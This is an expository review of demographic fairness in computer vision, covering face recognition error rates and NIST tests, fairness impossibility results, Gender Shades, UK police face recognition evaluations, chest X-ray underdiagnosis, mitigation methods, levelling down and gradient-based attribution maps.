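Face recognition needs its own error rates because it compares faces instead of choosing from a list of classes. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain that a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the program computes a similarity score from two such lists. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the program declares a match. Programs that guess a person's gender, like those in Gender Shades, work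 from a single photograph, so their error rates do not directly measure the accuracy of face recognition.

One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity, for example by comparing a traveller's face with a passport photograph. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it rejects. Raising the similarity threshold for a match lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

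The false match rate also depends on which strangers the testers compare. Grother and colleagues criticise tests that pair people at random, because an impostor will usually choose a passport belonging to someone of the same sex, age and ethnicity. Random pairs are easier to tell apart, so they make a system look more secure than it is.

One-to-many identification compares a photograph, called the probe, with a gallery of stored photographs. It has two error rates, one for false alarms and one for misses. A false alarm occurs when the person in the probe is not in the gallery but the search returns someone. A miss occurs when the person is in the gallery but the search fails to return them.

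### Searching 100,000 photographs

A search gives the system many chances to make a false match. If the gallery contains N people and each comparison has the same false match rate, FMR, then the chance of at least one false match for someone who is absent is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 100,000 photographs of different people has a 9.5% chance of returning at least one false match. At a rate of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%. To limit false matches to one search in 100 with a gallery of a million people, the false match rate would have to be about one in 100 million.

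The formula wrongly assumes that the comparisons are independent. They all use the same probe, and some faces resemble many others. Suppose half of all probes have a false match rate of two in a hundred thousand and the other half never match a stranger. The average is still one in a hundred thousand, but the chance of a false alarm falls from 63% to 43%, because the false matches are concentrated in fewer searches. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) tested an open-source system in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* and found that a version of the formula somewhat overestimated false alarms.

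Some search programs do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so the formula does not apply to them. Grother and colleagues found several whose false alarm rates hardly depended on gallery size. In police investigations, operators often set no threshold and have the program return a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50, for a person to review. Every search for someone who is not in the gallery then returns innocent people. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises earlier studies showing that a larger gallery is more likely to contain a strong lookalike, which makes the reviewer's task harder.

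The make-up of the gallery matters too. Suppose a system has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between two men or two women, and 1 in 1,000,000 between a man and a woman. It treats the sexes equally by the criteria for verification. But if the gallery holds 90,000 men and 10,000 women, a person who is not in it has a 60% chance of causing a false alarm if he is a man and 17% if she is a woman.

Drozdowski and colleagues call this the watchlist imbalance effect. In their tests, the false match rate was almost four times as high between women as between men. But when men made up 90% of the gallery, men had more false alarms than women.

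### One threshold, different error rates

Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone, but a threshold that suits one group may be too low for another. Suppose similarity scores between strangers are normally distributed in two groups, with the same spread. A threshold 4.26 standard deviations above group A's average gives that group a false match rate of one in a hundred thousand. If group B's average is half a standard deviation higher, its rate is about eight in a hundred thousand. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, one possible cause of such a shift is that the training images included too few people from the group.

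The scores for two photographs of the same person may also be higher in group B. Its members would then have fewer false non-matches, so they could unlock their own phones more reliably, but strangers who resemble them could also unlock those phones more easily. A study that reports only one of the two error rates could therefore make either group look worse off. Grother and colleagues also criticise studies that compare false non-match rates at the same false match rate for each group. This means using a different threshold for each group, which hides the difference in false matches that a real system would have.

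Raising the threshold to reduce false matches in one group also makes the system wrongly reject more people in every group. In an example from Grother and colleagues, the owner of a system wants a false match rate of one in 5,000. Group X meets this target, but group Y's rate is one in 1,000. A threshold high enough to bring group Y down to the target makes group X's rate lower than the owner needs.

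Giving each group its own threshold would avoid this, but the system would need to know each person's group. A border gate could read it from the passport. Grother and colleagues object that impostors would then look for stolen passports from groups with low thresholds.

NIST's summary of verification tests lists both the worst group's false match rate and the ratio between the worst and best groups' rates. The two measures can rank systems differently. A system whose rates range from one in ten million to one in a million has a ratio of 10. Another, whose rates range from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000, has a ratio of only 2, although its worst group's false match rate is 100 times that of the first system's worst group.

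### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known results on conflicts between fairness criteria came from a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in this data (51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants), equal predictive value forces some difference in the error rates.

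The argument applies to any program that gives a yes-or-no answer. It has four premises:

1. The condition is more common in one group than in the other.
2. The program has the same predictive value in both groups.
3. It has the same miss rate (false negative rate) in both groups.
4. It finds some of the people with the condition, but some of its flags are wrong.

It follows that the false positive rates must differ. If p is the prevalence, the share of a group that has the condition, and PPV is the predictive value, then

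false positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − miss rate)

The second and third premises imply that the last two factors are the same for both groups, and the fourth implies that neither factor is zero. The first factor rises with prevalence, so the group with the higher prevalence has the higher false positive rate.

The scan-reading program, for example, has a predictive value of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.2. In group A, prevalence is 10%, so p/(1 − p) is 0.111 and the false positive rate has to be 2.2%. In group B, prevalence is 20%, so p/(1 − p) is 0.25 and the false positive rate has to be 5.0%. An engineer could lower group B's false positive rate to 2.2% without changing the predictive value, but the program would then miss 64% of the ill people in that group.

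Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, for example, 30% have the condition.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the condition receive the same average score in both groups.
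- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the program predicts perfectly. To see why, let x be the average score of people with the condition and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its prevalence, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives

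y = (1 − x) · p/(1 − p)

The two balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups. For prevalences of 10% and 20%, y would have to equal both 0.111 · (1 − x) and 0.25 · (1 − x). This is possible only if x is 1 and y is 0, meaning that the program's prediction for every person is correct and made with complete certainty.

Better data or methods cannot avoid this conflict unless they make prediction perfect, and the result also applies to scores that people assign. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal. More accurate predictions reduce the conflict, however. If the scan reader had a predictive value of 98% and a miss rate of 2%, its false positive rates would be 0.2% and 0.5%. Group B's rate would still be 2.25 times as high, but the gap would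 shrink from 2.8 percentage points to 0.3.

### Whether every criterion matters

One reply to these theorems is that a particular use may not need all the criteria. Grother and colleagues point out that at some entrances impostors almost never try to get in, so the only error rate that matters is how often the system rejects people who are allowed to enter. Chouldechova leaves statistical parity out of her analysis because she finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

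How a system is used also determines whom its errors harm. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the example of a casino that uses face recognition to spot big spenders, where a false match may bring a guest free hospitality. A false match in live surveillance can get someone removed from a stadium or wrongly detained. If a person who was refused a visa applies again under another name, a missed match benefits the applicant and harms the country.

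The reply works well for the entrance but less well for the scans. Doctors want a flag to mean the same thing in both groups, and ill people in both groups need the same chance of detection. If both conditions are met, though, healthy people in group B are more than twice as likely as those in group A to be sent for unnecessary tests. All three concerns are reasonable, so someone has to decide which inequality does the least harm. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

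### Choosing and labelling the groups

Researchers have to decide who belongs to which group before they can compare error rates. Racial categories vary from place to place, so many vision researchers use skin tone instead. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a review by Barrett and colleagues, which found that studies use many scales and often confuse skin tone with race.

The six-type Fitzpatrick scale was a common early choice for classifying skin tone. Dermatologists developed it to describe how skin reacts to the sun, mainly in white people. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) notes that critics still consider it skewed towards lighter skin, even after two darker types were added. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin in more detail. A scale that runs from light to dark can still miss differences in hue.

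Annotators often disagree about skin tone, and lighting changes how it looks in a photograph. FACET therefore asked three annotators to label each person and let them choose several tones on the Monk scale, which gives a range instead of a single value. It also warns against using the result as a proxy for race. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that the order in which annotators saw the tones could affect how uncertain they felt about their answers.

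Annotators can record only how a person appears to them, so FACET labels "perceived gender presentation" instead of gender. Perceived labels suit a study of how visible features affect a model. Researchers need people's own descriptions of themselves to learn whether those who identify as Black or as women receive worse service, but photographs from the web rarely include these descriptions.

Official records have gaps as well. NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity for its test of search programs, so it uses country of birth as a proxy. It selects countries with little recent immigration from other continents and combines them into four regions. This makes the samples larger but treats, for example, Nigeria's many ethnic groups as one. About 1,000 of the 349,746 people in the gallery appear under both sexes, because of typing errors or because they changed the sex they reported.

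Comparing groups by one attribute at a time can miss differences between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a test has equal numbers of lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women. If the error rate is 10% for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women and 2% for the other two groups, then men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people all have an average error rate of 6%, and the difference appears only when all four groups are compared.

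Each added attribute makes the groups smaller. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions already give 50 groups. If a program makes no errors on 50 images from one group, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of independent tests. By the same rule, showing that a false match rate is below one in a hundred thousand takes 300,000 comparisons without an error. Photographs of 775 people provide almost that many pairs, but Grother and colleagues warn that such pairs are not independent because each photograph appears in many of them.

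Having few test images per group also makes it hard to identify the worst-served group. If a program had a true error rate of 5% in each of 50 groups and researchers tested 100 images from each, there would be a 76% chance that at least one group showed an error rate of 10% or more.

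## Measured differences between groups and attempts to reduce them

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. It compared their error rates by skin type and gender together. Existing photo collections included too few dark-skinned women for this comparison, with only 4.4% in one US government benchmark.

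Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Types I to III counted as lighter skin and types IV to VI as darker.

| Product, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
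|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the predictive value. But the Microsoft and IBM figures add up to the overall rates only if each is the share of a group's faces that the program got wrong.)

The African portraits varied more in pose and were often less sharp than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were consistently good. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, too few to show that the true error rate for them was near zero. However, the program correctly classified all of the roughly 190 darker-skinned men from the same parliament,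 so poor photographs are unlikely to explain its errors on darker-skinned women.

### What changed after Gender Shades

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested newer versions of the same products on the same portraits. The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM, and overall error had fallen for all three. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker women. This contrast suggests that the publicity prompted the improvements, though companies that knew about the benchmark could also have tuned their programs to similar portraits.

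Amazon correctly objected that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person. Another objection is that skin colour itself may not cause the errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) changed the skin colour in photographs and found that the classifiers' answers mostly stayed the same. Tests with the hair cropped out showed that hair did not explain the gap either, and the evidence pointed to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to make-up. Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or styles that were rare in the training data. The measured gap still stands, but these results mean that adjusting the colours in the training images would probably not close it.

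### False matches and missed matches in NIST's tests

In a 2019 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother and colleagues tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. NIST announced that most of the algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false non-match rates mostly differed by a factor of less than three. False match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, and they were usually two to five times as high for women as for men. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is a cause.

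NIST explains that false non-matches depend strongly on image quality, so a camera that underexposes dark skin, overexposes fair skin or is at the wrong height for a tall person can create a gap in false non-match rates between groups. False matches can occur even with perfect photographs when two people look alike. Better lighting at a border gate would therefore reduce wrongful rejections of travellers but do little to stop impostors.

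The most accurate algorithms rarely missed a match in any group, so any difference between groups in missed matches was small. Some of the search algorithms also showed no detectable difference in false alarms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that companies are unlikely to sell the weaker algorithms, many of which were at an early stage of development. It also notes that in one example the false match rates were low even for the groups with higher rates, at 0.1% for black women (ten times the rate for white men) and 0.025% for black men (2.5 times).

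If comparisons were independent, a search of 1,000 photographs at these rates would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false match for a black woman, compared with about 10% for a white man.

Newer algorithms make fewer errors overall. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* reports that the top 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard all miss fewer than 1% of matches when false positives are held at 0.3%. Those rates are averages, however, and Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that gaps between groups remained in the September 2026 results.

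### The Police National Database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs with software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested that software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from six groups. The table shows how often the software found someone who was in the gallery, and how often it returned a false match for someone who was not.

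| Threshold | Person found, all groups | False alarm, Black women | False alarm, Black men | False alarm, White women | False alarm, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false alarm rate was also high for Asian men (5.3%) and Asian women (3.0%). Newspapers reported that Black women had almost 100 times as many false alarms as White women. That ratio is very uncertain, because the 0.1% rate for White women represents only about one search with a false alarm. The gap itself is not in doubt. At a threshold of 0.7, it was much wider in percentage points, although the ratio was only about five.

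A threshold of 0.9 eliminated the false alarms but made the software miss some groups more often than others. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. The lowest rate was 83.0%, for Black men.

The share of searches for each group also affects who appears in the results. The laboratory estimated what would happen if police searched for people in proportion to arrests, with a threshold of 0.7. White men would account for 69% of the searches but 29% of the wrong people ranked first, which would still be the largest share of any group. For Black women, the figures would be 1% and 9%.

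The test gallery contains 30,000 images of each group, which makes comparison easier but does not match the real database. If that database's 19 million photographs follow the arrest figures, about 190,000 show Black women and 13 million show White men. The test's ratios therefore do not apply directly to police searches.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police leaders raised the threshold after learning of the problem in September 2024, then reversed the change a month later. At the higher setting, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. These percentages do not show how many of the lost matches would have been right and how many wrong. The police would not disclose the current threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the software finds a person in the gallery more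 than 99% of the time at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, reaching that rate required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version and that later ones had much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that this algorithm made no errors of either kind at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 (Idemia's scale differs from Cognitec's). At a threshold of 7727, far above that range, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, so the error-free range may shrink or disappear on stills from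 security cameras.

### Live cameras

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with those on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 89% of them when they were on the watchlist. The laboratory judged it equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

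For false alarms, this judgement rests on very little evidence. With a watchlist of 180,000, there were only seven false alarms, and they involved just three people, an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The published rates imply that the woman accounted for five of the seven. These are too few to show whether a gap exists. At lower thresholds, where there were more errors, the gap was significant. With a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected a false alarm for about one in 375 Black women who walked past, well above the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests.

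A separate Cambridge study tested Essex Police's Corsight system with paid actors. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. ZDNet Korea's *영국 경찰, 인종 편향 논란에 '실시간 안면 인식' 사용 일시 중단* (2026) reports that the recognition rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Black participants than for White ones. Black people also accounted for four of the six false identifications but only 23.8% of the observations. Both results would follow if the system gave higher similarity scores to Black faces in general, although six errors are again very few.

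### Soap, spices and household income

Gaps also appear when the picture contains no people. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (De Vries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested commercial programs on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. The programs were about ten percentage points less accurate on objects from homes with a monthly income below $50 than on those from homes above $3,500. They were 15 to 20 points less accurate on objects from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on those from the United States.

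One reason is that the same kind of object can look different from place to place. Soap may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another, and training collections contained far more pictures from Europe and North America. Surroundings also matter, because a program trained on pictures of spices on kitchen shelves may not recognise them elsewhere. Developers also often collected images by searching in English, which returns fewer pictures from places where people use other languages.

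Progress on standard benchmarks has not closed the gaps between regions. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested nearly 100 models and found accuracy gaps of 7 to 20 points between regions, even for CLIP models. The gaps were more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Weak models do badly everywhere, which leaves less room for a gap, but the result also means that new methods had raised accuracy more in richer regions.

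In models that learn from captions, the choice of language contributes to differences between groups. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) found that keeping only images with English captions improved results on standard benchmarks but harmed recognition of objects from poorer households. Training first on captions in all languages and then on English ones recovered much of the loss without lowering the benchmark scores.

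### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-Served Patient Populations*, trained networks on three large American collections of chest X-rays. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a network labelled as having no finding. Patients mislabelled this way could be sent home untreated. Rates were higher for women, Black patients, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Rates were higher still for some combinations of groups, such as Hispanic women.

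Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that these differences do not prove the networks were at fault. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it may have made more errors for some groups. If doctors had missed disease in some patients, the labels would also contain those mistakes, and a test against the same labels could not reveal them.

They also pointed to differences in how common disease was in each group. Suppose a certain shadow is four times as likely on the X-ray of an ill person as on that of a healthy one. In a group where 30% of patients are ill, a patient with the shadow has a 63% chance of being ill. In a group where 10% are ill, the chance is 31%. A calibrated network that can tell the groups apart and flags anyone above 50% will flag patients with the shadow in the first group but not in the second. This keeps the total number of errors low,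 but the network misses a larger share of the ill patients in the second group.

*AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from body mass index reached only 0.55 and those from the pattern of diseases 0.61, so neither could explain the result. The networks still did well on images so degraded that people could barely recognise them as X-rays.

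Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) caution that a network may contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that settings such as the contrast and angle of the X-ray influenced the prediction of race, partly because hospitals had taken the images of different groups in different ways. Adjusting the diagnostic scores for these settings, without using anyone's race, reduced the underdiagnosis gap.

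Models trained on images and text have similar gaps. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yuzhe Yang, Yujia Liu and colleagues (2025) compared such models with qualified radiologists on chest X-rays from several countries. The models missed more disease in marginalised groups than the radiologists did, most of all in groups such as Black women. Because the comparison uses radiologists as the standard, the gap cannot be explained simply by disease being harder to see in some patients.

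### Balanced data and data with consent

The obvious remedy for a group that is rare in the training data is to add more images of it. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this by training chest X-ray networks on sets with different shares of men and women. Networks did worse on a sex that was absent from the training set or made up only a quarter of it, while those trained on equal shares did well on both.

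Training on equal numbers of images from each group does not always make a model equally accurate for them. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center study that trained models to recognise gender from equal numbers of pictures of men and women. Every model was still at least somewhat more accurate for one than for the other. One group may vary more in appearance, or have poorer photographs or less reliable labels, and balancing the number of images does not correct these differences.

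Collecting more faces also raises the problem of consent, because many datasets consist of photographs taken from the web without permission. *Fair Human-Centric Image Dataset for Ethical AI Benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants were paid, gave informed consent, described their own ancestry and pronouns, and can withdraw their images.

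FHIBE is mainly for testing models, not training them. Its detailed labels can help locate the cause of a difference in accuracy. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her", and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. When asked neutral questions about people's jobs, image-text models sometimes described members of particular groups as sex workers, drug dealers or thieves.

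Requiring consent makes a dataset smaller. If FHIBE's participants were spread evenly over 50 groups, each group would have about 40 people, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

### Changing how a model trains

Reweighting gives each image from a small group more weight in the training loss. If a training set has 900 images from one group and 100 from another, weighting the second group's images nine times as heavily gives the two groups equal total weight in the loss. Group DRO, the worst-group method used on Waterbirds, adjusts such weights during training.

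Another approach tries to remove information about the group from the network. In its usual form, training alternates between two steps:

1. A second, smaller network learns to predict a patient's group from the features that the main network computes.
2. The main network adjusts its weights to diagnose disease well while making the smaller network's predictions as poor as possible.

If this works, the features no longer reveal the group, and the main network cannot use it as a shortcut. But the network may also lose useful information. Age, for example, is visible in a chest X-ray and affects the risk of many diseases.

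In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2023) compared eleven training methods, including ordinary training, on medical images. They tuned every method with equal care and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar data. None of the other ten was significantly fairer than ordinary training. The way the researchers chose the final model made more difference, because training produces many candidate models with similar average accuracy, and some of them serve the worst-off group much better than others.

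Choosing among these candidates takes almost no extra work, but requires group labels and enough validation images from each group. A method found "not significantly better" can still help in some cases, as the gains on Waterbirds show. In medical scans, however, a gap between groups may come from labels or disease rates instead of a shortcut.

### A threshold for each group

An owner can change the threshold at which a model raises a flag without changing the model itself. In the Cognitec results, with a threshold of 0.8 for everyone, 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not among the images searched gave a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.85 for Black women alone would have cut this to 1.2% without changing anyone else's results, but the share of Black women the software found would have fallen from 99.4% to 98.0%.

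Using a different threshold for each group works here because the scores ran too high for one group. A border gate could read a person's group from a passport, but a police officer with a blurred image from a shop camera would have to guess it. Changing the threshold also helps less when a model is worse at separating ill from healthy people in one group. It then exchanges missed disease for false alarms in that group without making the model any better at separating the two. In many countries, the law may also forbid treating people differently by race, even to reduce an inequality.

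### A fair model in another hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether these corrections last. They trained models on chest X-rays from several sources and on images of skin and eyes. Models that encoded more information about age, race or sex tended to have larger fairness gaps. Reweighting, Group DRO and removing group information could shrink the gaps on data from the same source as the training data, with little loss of accuracy.

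The models that were fairest on data from the original source were often no longer the fairest at other hospitals, partly because a fairness correction fits a particular mixture of patients, equipment and disease rates. Suppose an engineer sets thresholds so that a model misses 10% of ill patients in each of two groups. If one group's scores are lower at a second hospital, perhaps because the hospital treats them in a different ward with portable scanners, the same model will miss more ill patients in that group.

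Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave better results at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups at the original hospital. The case for removing group information is therefore stronger than it appears from MEDFAIR's averages. But this is a tendency across many models and may not hold for a particular one, so a hospital would still need to measure error rates for its own patients.

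### Levelling down

Some remedies close a gap only by making a model worse for the better-served group. The philosopher Derek Parfit coined the term "levelling down objection" for the argument that a change that harms some people and benefits nobody cannot be an improvement, even if it makes everyone more equal.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that common fairness methods often narrowed gaps by lowering accuracy for every group, including the worst-served one. The group that had done best lost the most. Haoran Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported the same pattern in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, where methods that equalised error rates made performance worse for all groups. Methods that aimed to help the worst group did no better than balancing the data.

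Zietlow and colleagues' explanation is that large networks often classify nearly all of their training images correctly in every group, which leaves hardly any gap in the training data for a fairness method to reduce. The gap appears only on new images, because the network has learned too little about the smaller group. A penalty for unequal training errors adds no information about that group, but it can easily make the network less accurate on the others.

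In one defence of equality, the philosopher Larry Temkin argues that it is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still be wrong overall. This keeps equality as a value but gives a hospital no reason to install a worse scan reader.

A more practical reply is that a loss of average accuracy may come with a gain for the people who matter most in a given use. When police raise the Cognitec threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the software finds fewer people in every group, which looks like levelling down, but false alarms for Black women fall from 9.9% to zero. Anyone the police would have wrongly investigated is better off. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how one weighs that person's interest against that of a victim whose attacker goes unidentified. The reply does not apply to a medical scan model that becomes worse at telling illness from health in every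 group.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, accept the objection and propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group. Developers would have to improve performance for any group below that level, without limiting how well the system performs for others. The companies in Gender Shades came close to this when error rates for darker-skinned women fell and overall accuracy rose. Zietlow and colleagues also improved results for disadvantaged groups by generating extra training examples for them. Such improvements usually require new data or a better model. Until a developer has one, the owner of an existing system can only change its thresholds, restrict its use or switch it off.

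## Heat maps as explanations of a prediction

Error rates can show that a model fails one group of patients more often than another, but not why. To look for the reason, engineers often use an attribution map, a heat map that scores each part of an image by its supposed contribution to a prediction. Most attribution methods are post hoc, meaning they are applied after a model is trained, and explain one prediction at a time. Buhrmester, Münch and Arens (2019), in *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, point out that post hoc methods are easy to apply to different models but reveal less about a model as a whole.

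### Four aims of an explanation

People want explanations for different purposes:

- **Describing the computation.** A researcher wants to know which parts of the image affected the model's output.
- **Persuading a user.** A supplier wants doctors to accept its software. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, a study with hospital pathologists, pursues this aim.
- **Finding faults.** *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) gives the example of a model that correctly reports a collapsed lung but has responded to a chest tube or a fold of skin.
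- **Justifying a decision.** Buhrmester and colleagues compare a model's error with a doctor's, where the patient wants to know whether the mistake was excusable.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the tag, which a radiologist would find absurd, while a map that highlighted the lungs would look plausible but hide the fault. Plausibility is enough to persuade, but the other three aims need faithfulness. A justification also needs good reasons, which a faithful map of the tag would not provide.

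Studies often measure the plausibility of heat maps because it is easier than testing whether the model used the highlighted regions. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, and the score does not measure whether the model used the regions highlighted in the maps.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

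The simplest map is the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, the same kind of gradient that attackers follow. It shows how small changes to the pixels would affect the score, not which pixels produced it. In *Chester* (2019), a chest X-ray system, the gradient can be high beside a nodule as well as on it, because changing the surroundings alters the nodule's effect on the score. Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

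A gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A function f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns x no importance, although f would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, a network's score for "cat" may be so close to its maximum that a small change to the whiskers makes no difference to it.

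Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the actual image x. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the points on the line are 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For an image, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

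The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness, so they depend on the baseline x′. With a baseline of 0.5, the attribution of x in the example is 0.5, and with a baseline of 1 it is 0. Each is the correct change in f between that baseline and x = 2, but a user who sees only a heat map may not know which baseline was used. In a photograph, a black baseline gives every pure black pixel an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. The map then shows zero attribution for a panda's black patches, even if the model relies on them. A white baseline has the same effect on the white fur.

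Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method, integrated gradients, by listing properties that any attribution should have. They had found that tests on real networks could not separate the faults of the map from those of the model or the test. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), later work found counterexamples to their claim that the method was unique, but it is the only method that satisfies certain other sets of properties.

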